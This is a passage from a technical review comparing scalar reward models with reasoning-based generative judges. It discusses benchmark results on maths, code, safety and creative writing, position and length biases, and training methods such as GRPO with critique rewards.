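The other studies also point to a larger benefit on unfamiliar problems. Zhang and colleagues compared how many solutions the scalar model needed for its best result with how many the reasoning judge needed to match it. The scalar model needed 1.2 times as many on GSM8K, the source of the training problems, and 6.4 times as many on MATH, which was not used in training. On MATH, the judge did as well choosing among 5 solutions as the scalar model did choosing among 32. The factor of 6.4 fell to 2.5 when the researchers used a better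 selection method, adding up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer.

Lee and colleagues tested their models trained on MMLU-Pro on medical and legal exams. Both generative variants, including the process model that had lagged on MMLU-Pro, did significantly better than the scalar ones. They also trained separate models on each of the 14 subjects. The scalar models were much less accurate than versions trained on all subjects, while the generative models lost little accuracy and sometimes improved. A judge that can already reason about law needs fewer legal examples to become a competent checker than a new scalar head, which has to learn from the labels alone.

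### Training on human preferences

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used data closer to the original purpose of reward models. Its dataset contains 40,476 human comparisons, divided into general questions, science and technology, code, and languages other than English. At least three annotators judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most closely.

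The Bradley–Terry models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An attempt to train generative models from the same Llama, using a reinforcement learning recipe like DeepSeek-GRM's, failed. The generative models instead started from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a related model that already reasons before answering. Both kinds were trained on the same preference data, but their base models differ, and the generative models' base is smaller.

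The next table shows the generative model's accuracy with a single verdict minus that of the scalar model trained on the same data. Positive numbers mean the generative model was more accurate. The last row uses an older dataset by the same group. "English" means all parts except the multilingual one.

| Training data | RM-Bench Chat | RM-Bench Math | RM-Bench Code | RM-Bench Safety | JudgeBench Knowledge | JudgeBench Reasoning | JudgeBench Math | JudgeBench Coding |
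|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | +0.1 | +8.7 | +8.9 | −0.8 | +8.4 | +4.1 | +5.4 | +4.8 |
| English | −1.8 | +8.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | −3.3 | −5.1 | +1.8 | +19.0 |
| Multilingual | −9.0 | +9.5 | +7.9 | −1.2 | −1.3 | +3.1 | +5.4 | +14.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | −7.7 | +17.1 | +10.2 | −1.8 | −3.3 | +7.1 | −1.7 | +26.2 |

The generative models lead on code in every row and on RM-Bench's maths problems. They do no better on safety or chat, and two of the scalar models are far ahead on chat. JudgeBench's results vary more from row to row, partly because it has few questions. Its coding category has only 42, so each question is worth 2.4 points.

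Wang and colleagues summarize their results by comparing the best generative model with the best scalar model on each benchmark. The generative model scores higher on both, with 84.2% against 82.4% on RM-Bench and 75.1% against 73.7% on JudgeBench. But the two JudgeBench models were trained on different parts of the dataset. When both kinds are trained on the English data, the scalar model scores 0.3 points higher on JudgeBench.

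Averaging the ratings from 32 runs raised the generative models' scores, mostly in line with voting theory. With training on all the data, averaging raised accuracy on JudgeBench's reasoning questions from 73.5% to 83.7% but lowered it on knowledge questions from 71.4% to 70.8%.

In the published scores, a reasoning judge had a large lead over a scalar model in RM-Bench's chat category. Here, however, the scalar model trained on multilingual data scored 86.2% in that category, more than any of the generative models. It seems to have done better because style influenced it less. When the researchers replaced a concise wrong answer with a longer version, this model's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%, while that of the scalar model trained on English data fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. Changing the preference data thus removed most of the bias toward length without any written reasoning.

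The gains on code may come more from the base model than from training as a judge. The generative model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 81.0% on JudgeBench's coding questions, compared with 54.8% for the scalar model. It can't have learned much about checking code from that dataset, which left out coding prompts. A scalar model built on the same 49-billion-parameter base would show how much of this ability remains without written reasoning, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

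### Text output or reasoning

The four designs agree on the labels but differ in what else the reasoning judge received:

| Study | Base model | Direct judge included | Extra help for the reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Same for both kinds | Yes | Checks written by a program or Gemini 1.0 Pro, practice in solving problems, 32 votes |
| Mahan and colleagues | Same for both kinds | Yes | Its own reasoning, sorted by verdict, and 32 votes |
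| Lee and colleagues | Same for both kinds | No | Checks written by QwQ-32B, 10 votes |
| Wang and colleagues | Different | No | A base model already trained to reason, optional 32 votes |

The four studies provide little evidence about which kind would better predict what people like, because they rely mainly on tests where correctness, safety or another model's judgment determines the label. Even Wang and colleagues, who trained on human preferences, compared the two kinds on RM-Bench and JudgeBench rather than on new human choices.

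Only the two studies with a direct judge can separate the effect of text output from that of reasoning, and their results disagree. Zhang and colleagues found almost no benefit from text output alone. In Mahan and colleagues' test on unfamiliar reasoning problems, text output alone raised accuracy by more than 20 points over the scalar model, and adding reasoning raised it by another 16.4.

Differences between the tests may explain the conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one language model usually wrote all the candidate solutions to a problem, so right and wrong ones looked alike. RewardBench's right and wrong answers often come from different sources, and a scalar head trained on other data can rely on the wrong cues. The direct judge's pre-trained final layer may limit how much training changes it. Mahan and colleagues' direct judge also saw both answers at once, while their Bradley–Terry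 model scored them separately. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because their pairwise scalar model also generalized poorly. Razin and colleagues found that scalar models and direct judges both depend mainly on the model's internal representations, which gives no reason to expect a gap this large.

The studies also disagree about whether a generative reward model needs a base model that already reasons before it responds. Wang and colleagues concluded that it does after their own attempt failed. Mahan and colleagues succeeded with a much smaller Llama that had no such training, which they trained on its own right and wrong verdicts. Hong and colleagues started from the same small Llama for Think-RM, but trained it to imitate long chains of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The requirement therefore seems specific to Wang and colleagues' method, which relies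 on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning that the base model doesn't yet produce.

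## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in one model

Models trained on the same labels can still differ in several ways. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers can test a single model with and without it. Some recent language models, called hybrids, have a setting that determines whether they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The weights are the same in both modes, so a difference in accuracy comes almost entirely from the reasoning or from chance. With an ordinary model, researchers can use the prompt to ask for either an explanation followed by a verdict or the verdict alone.

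Switching reasoning on and off in one model can show whether a judge does better when it reasons. Scalar reward models have no reasoning to switch on, so this design can't show whether a reasoning judge beats a scalar model. Most of the models in the three studies below also had no special training as judges.

A judge with reasoning switched off may still explain its verdict briefly. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the model for a short explanation even in its non-reasoning mode. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) seem to have allowed one too, because their non-reasoning judge used far more computation on its output than a bare verdict needs. If so, both studies compare long reasoning with a brief explanation. Wang and colleagues, who measured how reasoning narrows a judge's scores, compared a brief explanation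 with none.

### Accuracy by type of task

Jayarao and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of hybrid models, as judges on RewardBench. They showed the models each pair of responses in both orders. The table gives their accuracy with reasoning off and on.

| Category | 0.6B, off | 0.6B, on | 1.7B, off | 1.7B, on | 4B, off | 4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
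| Chat Hard | 44.5% | 46.6% | 46.6% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% | 48.1% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% | 70.3% | 65.8% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Averaged over the four categories, reasoning added about 10 points at every model size, but the gains on some categories changed with size. The gain on the Reasoning category (maths and code) stayed between 19 and 21 points. On ordinary chat, the gain shrank from 19 points to 1 as the model grew, since the largest model already got 95% of those pairs right. On Chat Hard, it grew from 2 points to 19. The smallest model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard in both modes, so reasoning seems to need some basic competence. The gap between the modes was larger on Reasoning than on Chat Hard at all three sizes, although Jayarao and colleagues write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap.

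Several subsets of Chat Hard contain pairs designed to mislead the judge. In some pairs, the worse answer performs a task similar to the one requested, and in others it is eloquent but wrong. A judge can find these faults by checking each answer against the instruction, so the gain on Chat Hard fits the theory that reasoning helps with checkable steps. It gives little evidence about whether reasoning helps to predict which of two sound answers people will like.

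The researchers also counted how often each mode was right when the other was wrong. The percentages match the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model on three of the four categories:

| Category | Only the reasoning mode right | Only the non-reasoning mode right |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Chat Hard | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| Safety | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Reasoning | 16.6% | 1.7% |

Reasoning made correct verdicts wrong on 1.7% to 4.0% of items, depending on the category. The number of errors it corrected varied much more. Some of these changes come from random sampling, which both modes use, so a second run in the same mode would also reverse some verdicts.

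Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On all three benchmarks, reasoning improved accuracy most on maths and coding questions, relative to the extra computation it used. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy. The overall gain on a benchmark therefore depends heavily on its mix of questions. Maths and coding make up 48% of RewardBench, but only 26% of the JudgeBench version and 10% of the RewardBench 2 subset used in the study.

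Reasoning raised the overall score from 70.0% to 78.4% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the one with 4 billion and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the one with 8 billion. Zhang and colleagues report that there is less to gain from choosing between the two modes as models get larger, because the non-reasoning mode improves. But the average benefit of reasoning did not shrink steadily. It was 8.3 points for the smallest model, 4.5 for the middle one and 5.7 for the largest. Reasoning removed 28%, 25% and 32% of the errors made without it. These models are also far smaller than leading ones, so the trend may not continue.

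This design can't separate two possible explanations for the concentration in maths and code. These tasks may suit reasoning because they break into steps, or the reasoning mode may be strongest there because its developers trained it on problems with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that such training teaches a model to solve problems without optimizing its judging, and they take the results as evidence that the skill transfers to judging. A model trained to reason about tone or humor might show a different pattern.

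### Computation

Jayarao and colleagues also tried cheaper-looking ways of helping the non-reasoning judge. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four categories, with computation relative to the plain non-reasoning judge:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning judge | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Three judgments combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven labelled examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
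| A written rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning mode | 89.7% | 1.8 |

The figure understates the work the reference answer requires because it leaves out writing the answer. The small gain from combining three judgments agrees with voting theory, which predicts little benefit when a judge repeats the same error.

Reasoning seems to add much more computation in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, where the 4-billion-parameter model used 6.3 times as many tokens in its reasoning mode. The difference is mostly because Jayarao and colleagues estimate all the arithmetic, including that for reading the question and both answers, which is the same in either mode. For the output alone, their estimates rise by a factor of 3.6 on safety and 7.3 on maths and code. Their absolute figures should be treated with caution, because they list the same amount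 of arithmetic for reading in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, although a larger model needs more for each token. The ratios should be less affected, since any error in the assumed model size affects the estimates for both modes.

### Verdicts that reasoning changed

Zhang and colleagues examined individual cases to see why reasoning helps or hurts. One maths question depended on counting the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. That range has seven multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, for a total of eight. The non-reasoning judge preferred an answer that undercounted the factors of 7 in 49, because that answer's explanation was more detailed. The reasoning judge did the calculation and chose the other answer.

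On an easy question about why Mars looks red, the model chose the answer naming iron oxide over the one naming copper oxide, with reasoning on or off. The copper oxide error was easy to identify without reasoning, so generating the extra text only used more compute.

The failure case is a multiple-choice question from JudgeBench about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. Assistant B chose option D and was labeled the better response. The reasoning judge preferred Assistant A. It criticized B for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz fork is better than a 256 Hz one, although the benchmark tests only whether the chosen option is correct. Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of reasoning that widens the evaluation to include irrelevant considerations.

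The example only partly supports that explanation. The reasoning judge also treated option I as the right answer, so it would have preferred A even if it had ignored the quality of the explanations. A gap in medical knowledge may have been the main cause of its error. The non-reasoning judge didn't show better knowledge. It accepted three options as correct and preferred B partly because B committed to one and gave more detail. It reached the right verdict for weak reasons, and a more careful judge with the same knowledge could easily have done worse.

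Irrelevant criteria therefore remain a plausible but unmeasured cause of failure. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the spoiled verdicts involved them. Measuring this would require reading the reasoning in a random sample of those verdicts and separating irrelevant criteria from factual errors.

### Position and other biases

A judge's verdict should not change when the answers swap places or when someone adds an irrelevant remark. Jayarao and colleagues tested this with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 1,000 RewardBench items. In one test they swapped the answers. In the others they altered the prompt or an answer and checked whether the verdict stayed the same:

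| Change | Consistency, reasoning off | Consistency, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one assistant | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming an assistant as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Giving an assistant a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
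| Making the worse answer longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

The average rose from 85.3% to 91.1%. Much of the improvement came from maths and code, where consistency when the answers swapped places rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. On ordinary chat it stayed at 95.3%. With the assistants named, the reasoning judge was slightly less consistent on chat and on Chat Hard, where its consistency fell from 85.7% to 83.7%. The paper's statement that the reasoning mode is consistently 5 to 12 points better on Chat Hard does not account for this result.

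This pattern suggests that reasoning makes a judge more consistent mainly by making it surer of the right answer. A judge that finds an error in a proof can reject the proof in either position. Answer order has more influence when the judge has no clear reason to prefer one answer, and long reasoning doesn't necessarily supply such a reason on matters of taste. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer will give the same verdict in both orders.

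Wang and colleagues report the opposite effect for brief explanations, which made severe position bias more common. Both findings can be true, because a few sentences may be too short for a model to find a decisive error but long enough to turn a slight preference for the first answer into a firm verdict. The two studies also used different models, so the length of the reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

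A judge's probabilities can still be useful when its verdict changes with the order of the answers. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The two verdicts conflict and count as a tie, but the average probability of 65% favors A. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B give a brief explanation and then choose A, B or a tie. Combining its final verdicts from both orders gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities before choosing gave 73.1%.

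### When a brief explanation lowers accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three smaller judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which is specialized for evaluation. They used RewardBench and MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human votes on pairs of answers. They kept only the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the voters were unanimous, which removed many of the closest comparisons.

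They asked for judgments in three formats. The judge could mark each answer in a separate prompt, mark both answers in one prompt, or name the better answer. For the first two formats, taking the mean of the possible marks gave higher accuracy without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons, 15 of 20 for each format. The results for Llama show how much the format matters:

| Format | RewardBench, with explanation | RewardBench, without | Reasoning category, with explanation | Reasoning category, without |
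|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking separately | 72.7% | 79.3% | 70.2% | 81.9% |
| Marking both in one prompt | 72.1% | 76.8% | 81.7% | 87.6% |
| Naming the better answer | 74.2% | 68.6% | 78.3% | 64.6% |

Writing an explanation before judging lowered Llama's accuracy on maths and code by 11.7 points when the model scored answers separately, but raised it by 13.7 points when the model chose the better answer. The questions were the same, so the type of task can't explain the reversal. It is partly explained by how the researchers read the scores. With separate scoring, removing the explanation raised Llama's overall accuracy by 6.6 points when they used the mean score, but by only 2.6 when they used the most likely score. Explanations narrowed the spread of scores, so taking the mean recovered less extra information.

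Wang and colleagues suggest that small models need to write an explanation to pick the better of two answers because comparing answers is harder than scoring one. When a judge scores both answers in one prompt, the first score can serve as an intermediate step. In an extreme case, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it had to pick the better answer without explaining. Accuracy so far below chance suggests a problem with the output format as well as with the judgment. The researchers obtained scores or verdicts without explanations by supplying the start of the smaller models' replies and reading the probabilities of the next token, a procedure that may not suit every model.

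Llama scored 81.9% on maths and code without an explanation, which is surprisingly high for separate marking. The formatting differences in RewardBench's maths pairs may have helped. If so, an explanation might lower accuracy by making the judge rely less on a cue that works only on this benchmark. Testing the same judge on RM-Bench, whose right and wrong answers have matching styles, would show whether it is still more accurate without an explanation.

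GPT-4o depended much less on the format. It got its best RewardBench result, 90.5%, when it named the better answer without explaining, compared with 88.6% when it explained first. On MT-Bench, explaining first improved its result by 1.4 points in the same format. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o ranked whole lists of answers. On three datasets, it was 3 to 8 points more accurate when it wrote the ranking immediately than when it first compared every pair. Those comparisons contained only symbols for better, worse or equal, so the experiment doesn't test reasoning in words.

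MT-Bench is the only test in these three studies made up entirely of people's votes on ordinary answers. When each judge uses the format and method of reading the score that suit it best, explanations make little difference for GPT-4o (87.3% with them, 86.8% without), Llama (82.6% and 82.4%), and Mistral (80.0% and 80.4%). Prometheus did better without them, scoring 81.6% compared with 78.4%. Picking the best of several results raises the scores in both conditions, but it prevents one badly chosen format from deciding the comparison.

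### Long reasoning and short explanations

The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both Qwen3 studies asked the judge to name the better answer, and Wang and colleagues' small judges also benefited from explaining in that format. In all three studies, then, small judges naming the better answer did better when they wrote more, whether that meant a few sentences instead of none or long reasoning instead of a short explanation.

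A comparison of two related 8-billion-parameter models supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.3% with a short explanation, while a Llama model of the same size that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.9%. The additional training changed the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, it suggests that a model of this size can gain more from reasoning than the small benefit Llama got from being prompted to explain itself.

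The results conflict only when the judge marks answers separately, a format neither Qwen3 study tested. Evidence from trained judges suggests that reasoning can help in this format too. In *Generative Verifiers*, a judge trained to reason about one solution at a time beat a direct judge, but each of its scores was an average over 32 verdicts. Wang and colleagues used judges that were not trained for the task and generated one explanation per judgment, choosing the most likely token at every step. Averaging over many sampled explanations could restore some of the lost spread. Their result is therefore a good reason not to add a brief explanation to a small, untrained judge that marks answers separately, but it is much weaker evidence against trained reasoning.

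### The conflicting results on safety

Results on safety are mixed and don't follow the pattern of either maths or ordinary chat. Zhang and colleagues found limited gains and some losses from reasoning. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, reasoning added 0.1 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 3.5 at 4 billion. In Wang and colleagues' study, Llama's safety accuracy with an explanation was 7.8 points lower when it scored answers separately and 5.4 points higher when it picked the better one. But safety accounted for much of the overall lead that Mahan and colleagues' trained judge had on RewardBench.

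One likely reason is that safety labels depend on a policy about which requests to refuse. RewardBench's safety section contains harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that sound dangerous but that it should answer. A judge can reason at length about a borderline request and still disagree with the labelers about whether to refuse it. Training on preference data can teach the judge the labelers' policy, which may explain why Mahan and colleagues saw a larger gain.

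Jayarao and colleagues' results with written rubrics support this explanation. A rubric raised safety accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5% at 1.7 billion parameters and from 84.2% to 95.3% at 4 billion. Both results were well above those of the reasoning mode. They conclude that a structured checklist suits safety better than open-ended reasoning. But they wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark, and the rubrics for harmful requests state that the correct behavior is to refuse. The judge therefore received part of the answer, which it wouldn't in ordinary use, where nobody has sorted the requests beforehand. Even with this help, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0%.

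A fairer comparison would give the judge one general safety policy for all requests, with reasoning off and on. Jayarao and colleagues report rubric results only for the non-reasoning mode, so their experiment doesn't show whether reasoning helps a judge apply a policy it already has.

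## Creative writing and other judgments of taste

So far, reasoning has helped most where a judge can check something, such as a calculation or whether a response followed an instruction. A short story offers little to check, and two readers can disagree about it without either being wrong. Two studies seem to contradict each other on whether reasoning helps in judging creative writing. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reported 78% accuracy for reward models without reasoning and only 72% for a judge trained to reason. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 81.8% for generative models that reason and 52.7% for scalar models.

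### Predicting Reddit votes

LitBench takes its stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories for a shared prompt and readers upvote their favourites. Fein and colleagues paired stories for the same prompt and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar counts. Older posts have had more time to collect votes, so the winner also had to be the later post. The winner was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced. This left 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards and 43,827 training pairs from earlier years.

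| Reward model | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Best scalar model, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Best direct judge, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Reasoning judge, trained on LitBench with explanations from GPT-4.1 | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |

The reasoning judge may have done badly because it learned to imitate what GPT-4.1 writes about stories, and GPT-4.1's own verdicts match the votes only 70% of the time (last row). The scalar model and the direct judge learned from the votes alone.

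Fein and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds noise when a model judges narrative quality. Their experiment supports this only for judges trained to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations and give one judgment per pair, since they didn't try reinforcement learning or majority voting. They also don't say whether GPT-4.1 knew the votes when it wrote those explanations. The reasoning judge improved with size, reaching 74% accuracy, while direct judges with about one billion parameters did nearly as well as the largest direct judges. All the untrained judges gave an explanation before their verdict, so the study doesn't show whether Claude would have done better without one.

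Votes reflect the taste of a particular audience. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke. A model trained on votes can learn how much these readers value twists and jokes, which GPT-4.1's general criteria for good prose may not capture.

To test whether the votes were informative about the quality of other stories, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts and ranked 64 stories per prompt with their scalar model. Crowd workers preferred the top-ranked story to the bottom-ranked one 57% of the time and the reverse 41% of the time, a small margin given that these were the best and worst of 64.

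### One model behind the 81.8%

WritingPreferenceBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*, has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems and fan fiction to product manuals. An automatic filter removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or ignored instructions. Trained annotators then scored each text from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original writing good enough to publish. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

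Ying and colleagues tested seven existing reward models without training them further:

| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning judge | 81.8% | 73.3% |
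| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning judge | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning judge | 56.8% | 50.3% |

The 52.7% is the average of all four scalar models in both languages, but the 81.8% is a single model's score in English. Averaged the same way, the three reasoning judges score 64.6%, which cuts the gap from 29 points to 12. Without the strongest judge, their average is about 58%. The scalar average is a little uncertain, since Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and AceMath have the same English score in seven of eight genres, probably because of a copying error.

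Reasoning alone can't explain the 81.8% score, because the other 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model also reasons and scores 25 points lower. Unlike the two DeepSeek versions, the stronger model learned from Claude's and o3's reasoning and follows a prompt that asks for weighted criteria. Listing criteria may help in judging writing, as broad reasoning helped with preference questions in *Beyond Length Scaling*, but Ying and colleagues didn't test this.

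Length is another possible explanation. The paper describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, which would give an advantage to a judge that favors detail. The order of the texts could also matter. The paper describes its reward models as scoring each text separately, but RM-R1 reads both and picks one, and the paper doesn't report which text came first.

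The same study also tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges, which averaged 53.9% accuracy. OpenAI's o3, at high reasoning effort, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. Claude Opus 4 scored 61.0% in English with extended reasoning, but Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without it, scored 68.7%. Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy (r = 0.08). The comparison is flawed because they count DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini as standard models, although both reason before they answer. Still, the result doesn't support the abstract's suggestion that judging subjective quality may require reasoning. They conclude that the reasoning models did not surpass task-specific training.

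The paper also emphasizes how unstable the models are across genres, with scores from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where the scores are consistent with a sample of only 11 pairs, with two correct answers at the low end and nine at the high end.

### Why the results differ

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Stories by Reddit users | Texts in many genres by language models |
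| Labels | Upvotes | Scores from trained annotators |
| Scalar models | Trained on votes from the same forum | Trained elsewhere, one of them for maths |
| Reasoning judges | Trained to imitate GPT-4.1 on the same forum's stories | Trained elsewhere, mostly with reinforcement learning |
| Length | Balanced | Preferred texts longer on average |
| Errors | Not screened separately | Screened out |

Most of the difference probably comes from the scalar models' training. Those tested on LitBench had trained on tens of thousands of choices by the same kind of reader, while those tested on WritingPreferenceBench had trained on other data. Models learn to detect errors from such data, but the researchers had removed many of those errors from the benchmark.

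In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) show how much training on the target domain can help. On their benchmark, a reward model must pick the best of four stories, so guessing scores 25%. Eight existing scalar models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, and GPT-4o scored 66.3%. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 100,000 pairs of stories raised its score from 53.5% to 75.0%.

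Some of that gain may depend on how the labels were made. Four language models voted on most of the benchmark's labels before people checked them, and a language model also chose the winner in roughly half the training pairs. The existing scalar models also tended to prefer stories by language models to those by people, which helps explain why several scored below chance.

Scalar models don't always do poorly on stories without such training. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several published reward models on LitBench. UltraRM-13B, a scalar model, scored 69.8%, ahead of a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge at 65.1%. This reverses the order on WritingPreferenceBench, so the generative models' advantage there may depend on the particular models or the kind of writing.

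The two original studies are therefore compatible. LitBench shows that when there are plenty of votes from the intended audience, training on the votes directly works better than training on explanations from a model that predicts those votes less well. WritingPreferenceBench shows that general scalar models can fail on creative writing and that one reasoning judge did much better, for reasons that remain unclear. Neither study compares scalar and generative reward models after equally good training.

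### Training both kinds on screenwriters' choices

Supporters of reasoning judges argue that explicit criteria matter more when there is no right answer. *UniCreative* (2026) makes this case for a pairwise judge that writes criteria for each request. It argues that these criteria keep the judgment close to what the user wanted and make it harder for a policy to earn reward through length alone. However, the judge may write criteria that readers don't care about.

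Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a scalar and a generative reward model on story preferences, using reinforcement learning for the generative one, which reasons before judging. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair in both orders and wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers kept only if both verdicts matched the screenwriters' choice. About 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, passed this filter. Random guessing would have passed a quarter.

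The judge first learned to imitate this reasoning. It then trained with GRPO on the pairs that had failed the filter, plus new ones on which several language models agreed. Confident mistakes and uncertain successes counted for more than other verdicts. The researchers tested everything on 500 further pairs labelled by screenwriters:

| Base model | Scalar model | Reasoning judge after imitation | Reasoning judge after reinforcement learning |
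|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

Gemini scored 60.0%. After training to imitate Gemini, the three judges scored within about three points of it, much as the LitBench judge ended up close to GPT-4.1. After reinforcement learning, all three scored higher than Gemini, by 4.5 to 8.3 points. The training pairs that Gemini had got wrong may be part of the reason, since they contain information Gemini could not supply. LitBench's negative result may therefore be due more to imitation than to reasoning.

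The comparison with scalar models is less convincing because the scalar baseline's accuracy, even at 54.1%, is hard to distinguish from guessing with 500 test pairs, whereas Fein and colleagues' scalar models reached 78% on their own task. Screenwriters' choices may be harder to predict than votes, or the scalar model may have had too little human data to learn from.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the training labels. Its main text describes the screenwriters' pairs, but according to an appendix, the preference data for both kinds of model came from language models such as Gemini and Claude. Li, Lei and colleagues also don't include a direct judge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the text format. Still, the experiment is the best evidence here that a reasoning judge can learn expert taste from little data.

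### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

*EnGRICH* gives a less encouraging picture of verdict rewards. Li, Wang and colleagues trained judges on 60,000 pairs, including some from LitBench's training set. Both of their base models wrote a critique before each verdict, with or without training. The table shows what happened when GRPO rewarded correct verdicts and when the researchers also rewarded good critiques:

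| Base model | Test | Before training | Verdict reward | Verdict and critique reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | RewardBench 2 | 52.3% | 62.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | LitBench | 62.8% | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | HelpSteer3 | 72.1% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | RewardBench 2 | 44.1% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | LitBench | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | HelpSteer3 | 71.3% | 75.8% | 77.7% |

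Verdict rewards added 10 to 11 points on RewardBench 2, where most labels depend on correctness, instruction following or safety. They added almost nothing on LitBench. The gain on HelpSteer3, which uses human preference labels, was in between, but some of it comes from training on similar data, because HelpSteer3 also supplied a fifth of the training pairs.

The critique reward starts from 12,000 of the HelpSteer3 pairs, for which annotators had explained their choice in writing. A helper model learns from these explanations to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another helper marks each point as correctly covered (m), missing (u) or wrong (e), and the critique's score is

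q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 plus a multiple of q, and a wrong verdict gets 0, however good the critique. If every sampled verdict on a pair is wrong, the judge tries again with feedback on which points one of its critiques missed or misstated, but without being given the right answer. This lets the judge learn from some of the difficult pairs that provide no training signal under ordinary GRPO.

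The critiques did become more like the human annotators'. Without the critique reward, 25.8% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with a critique that shared at most half of the annotators' core arguments, as measured using GPT-5.5. The full method reduced this to 17.1%.

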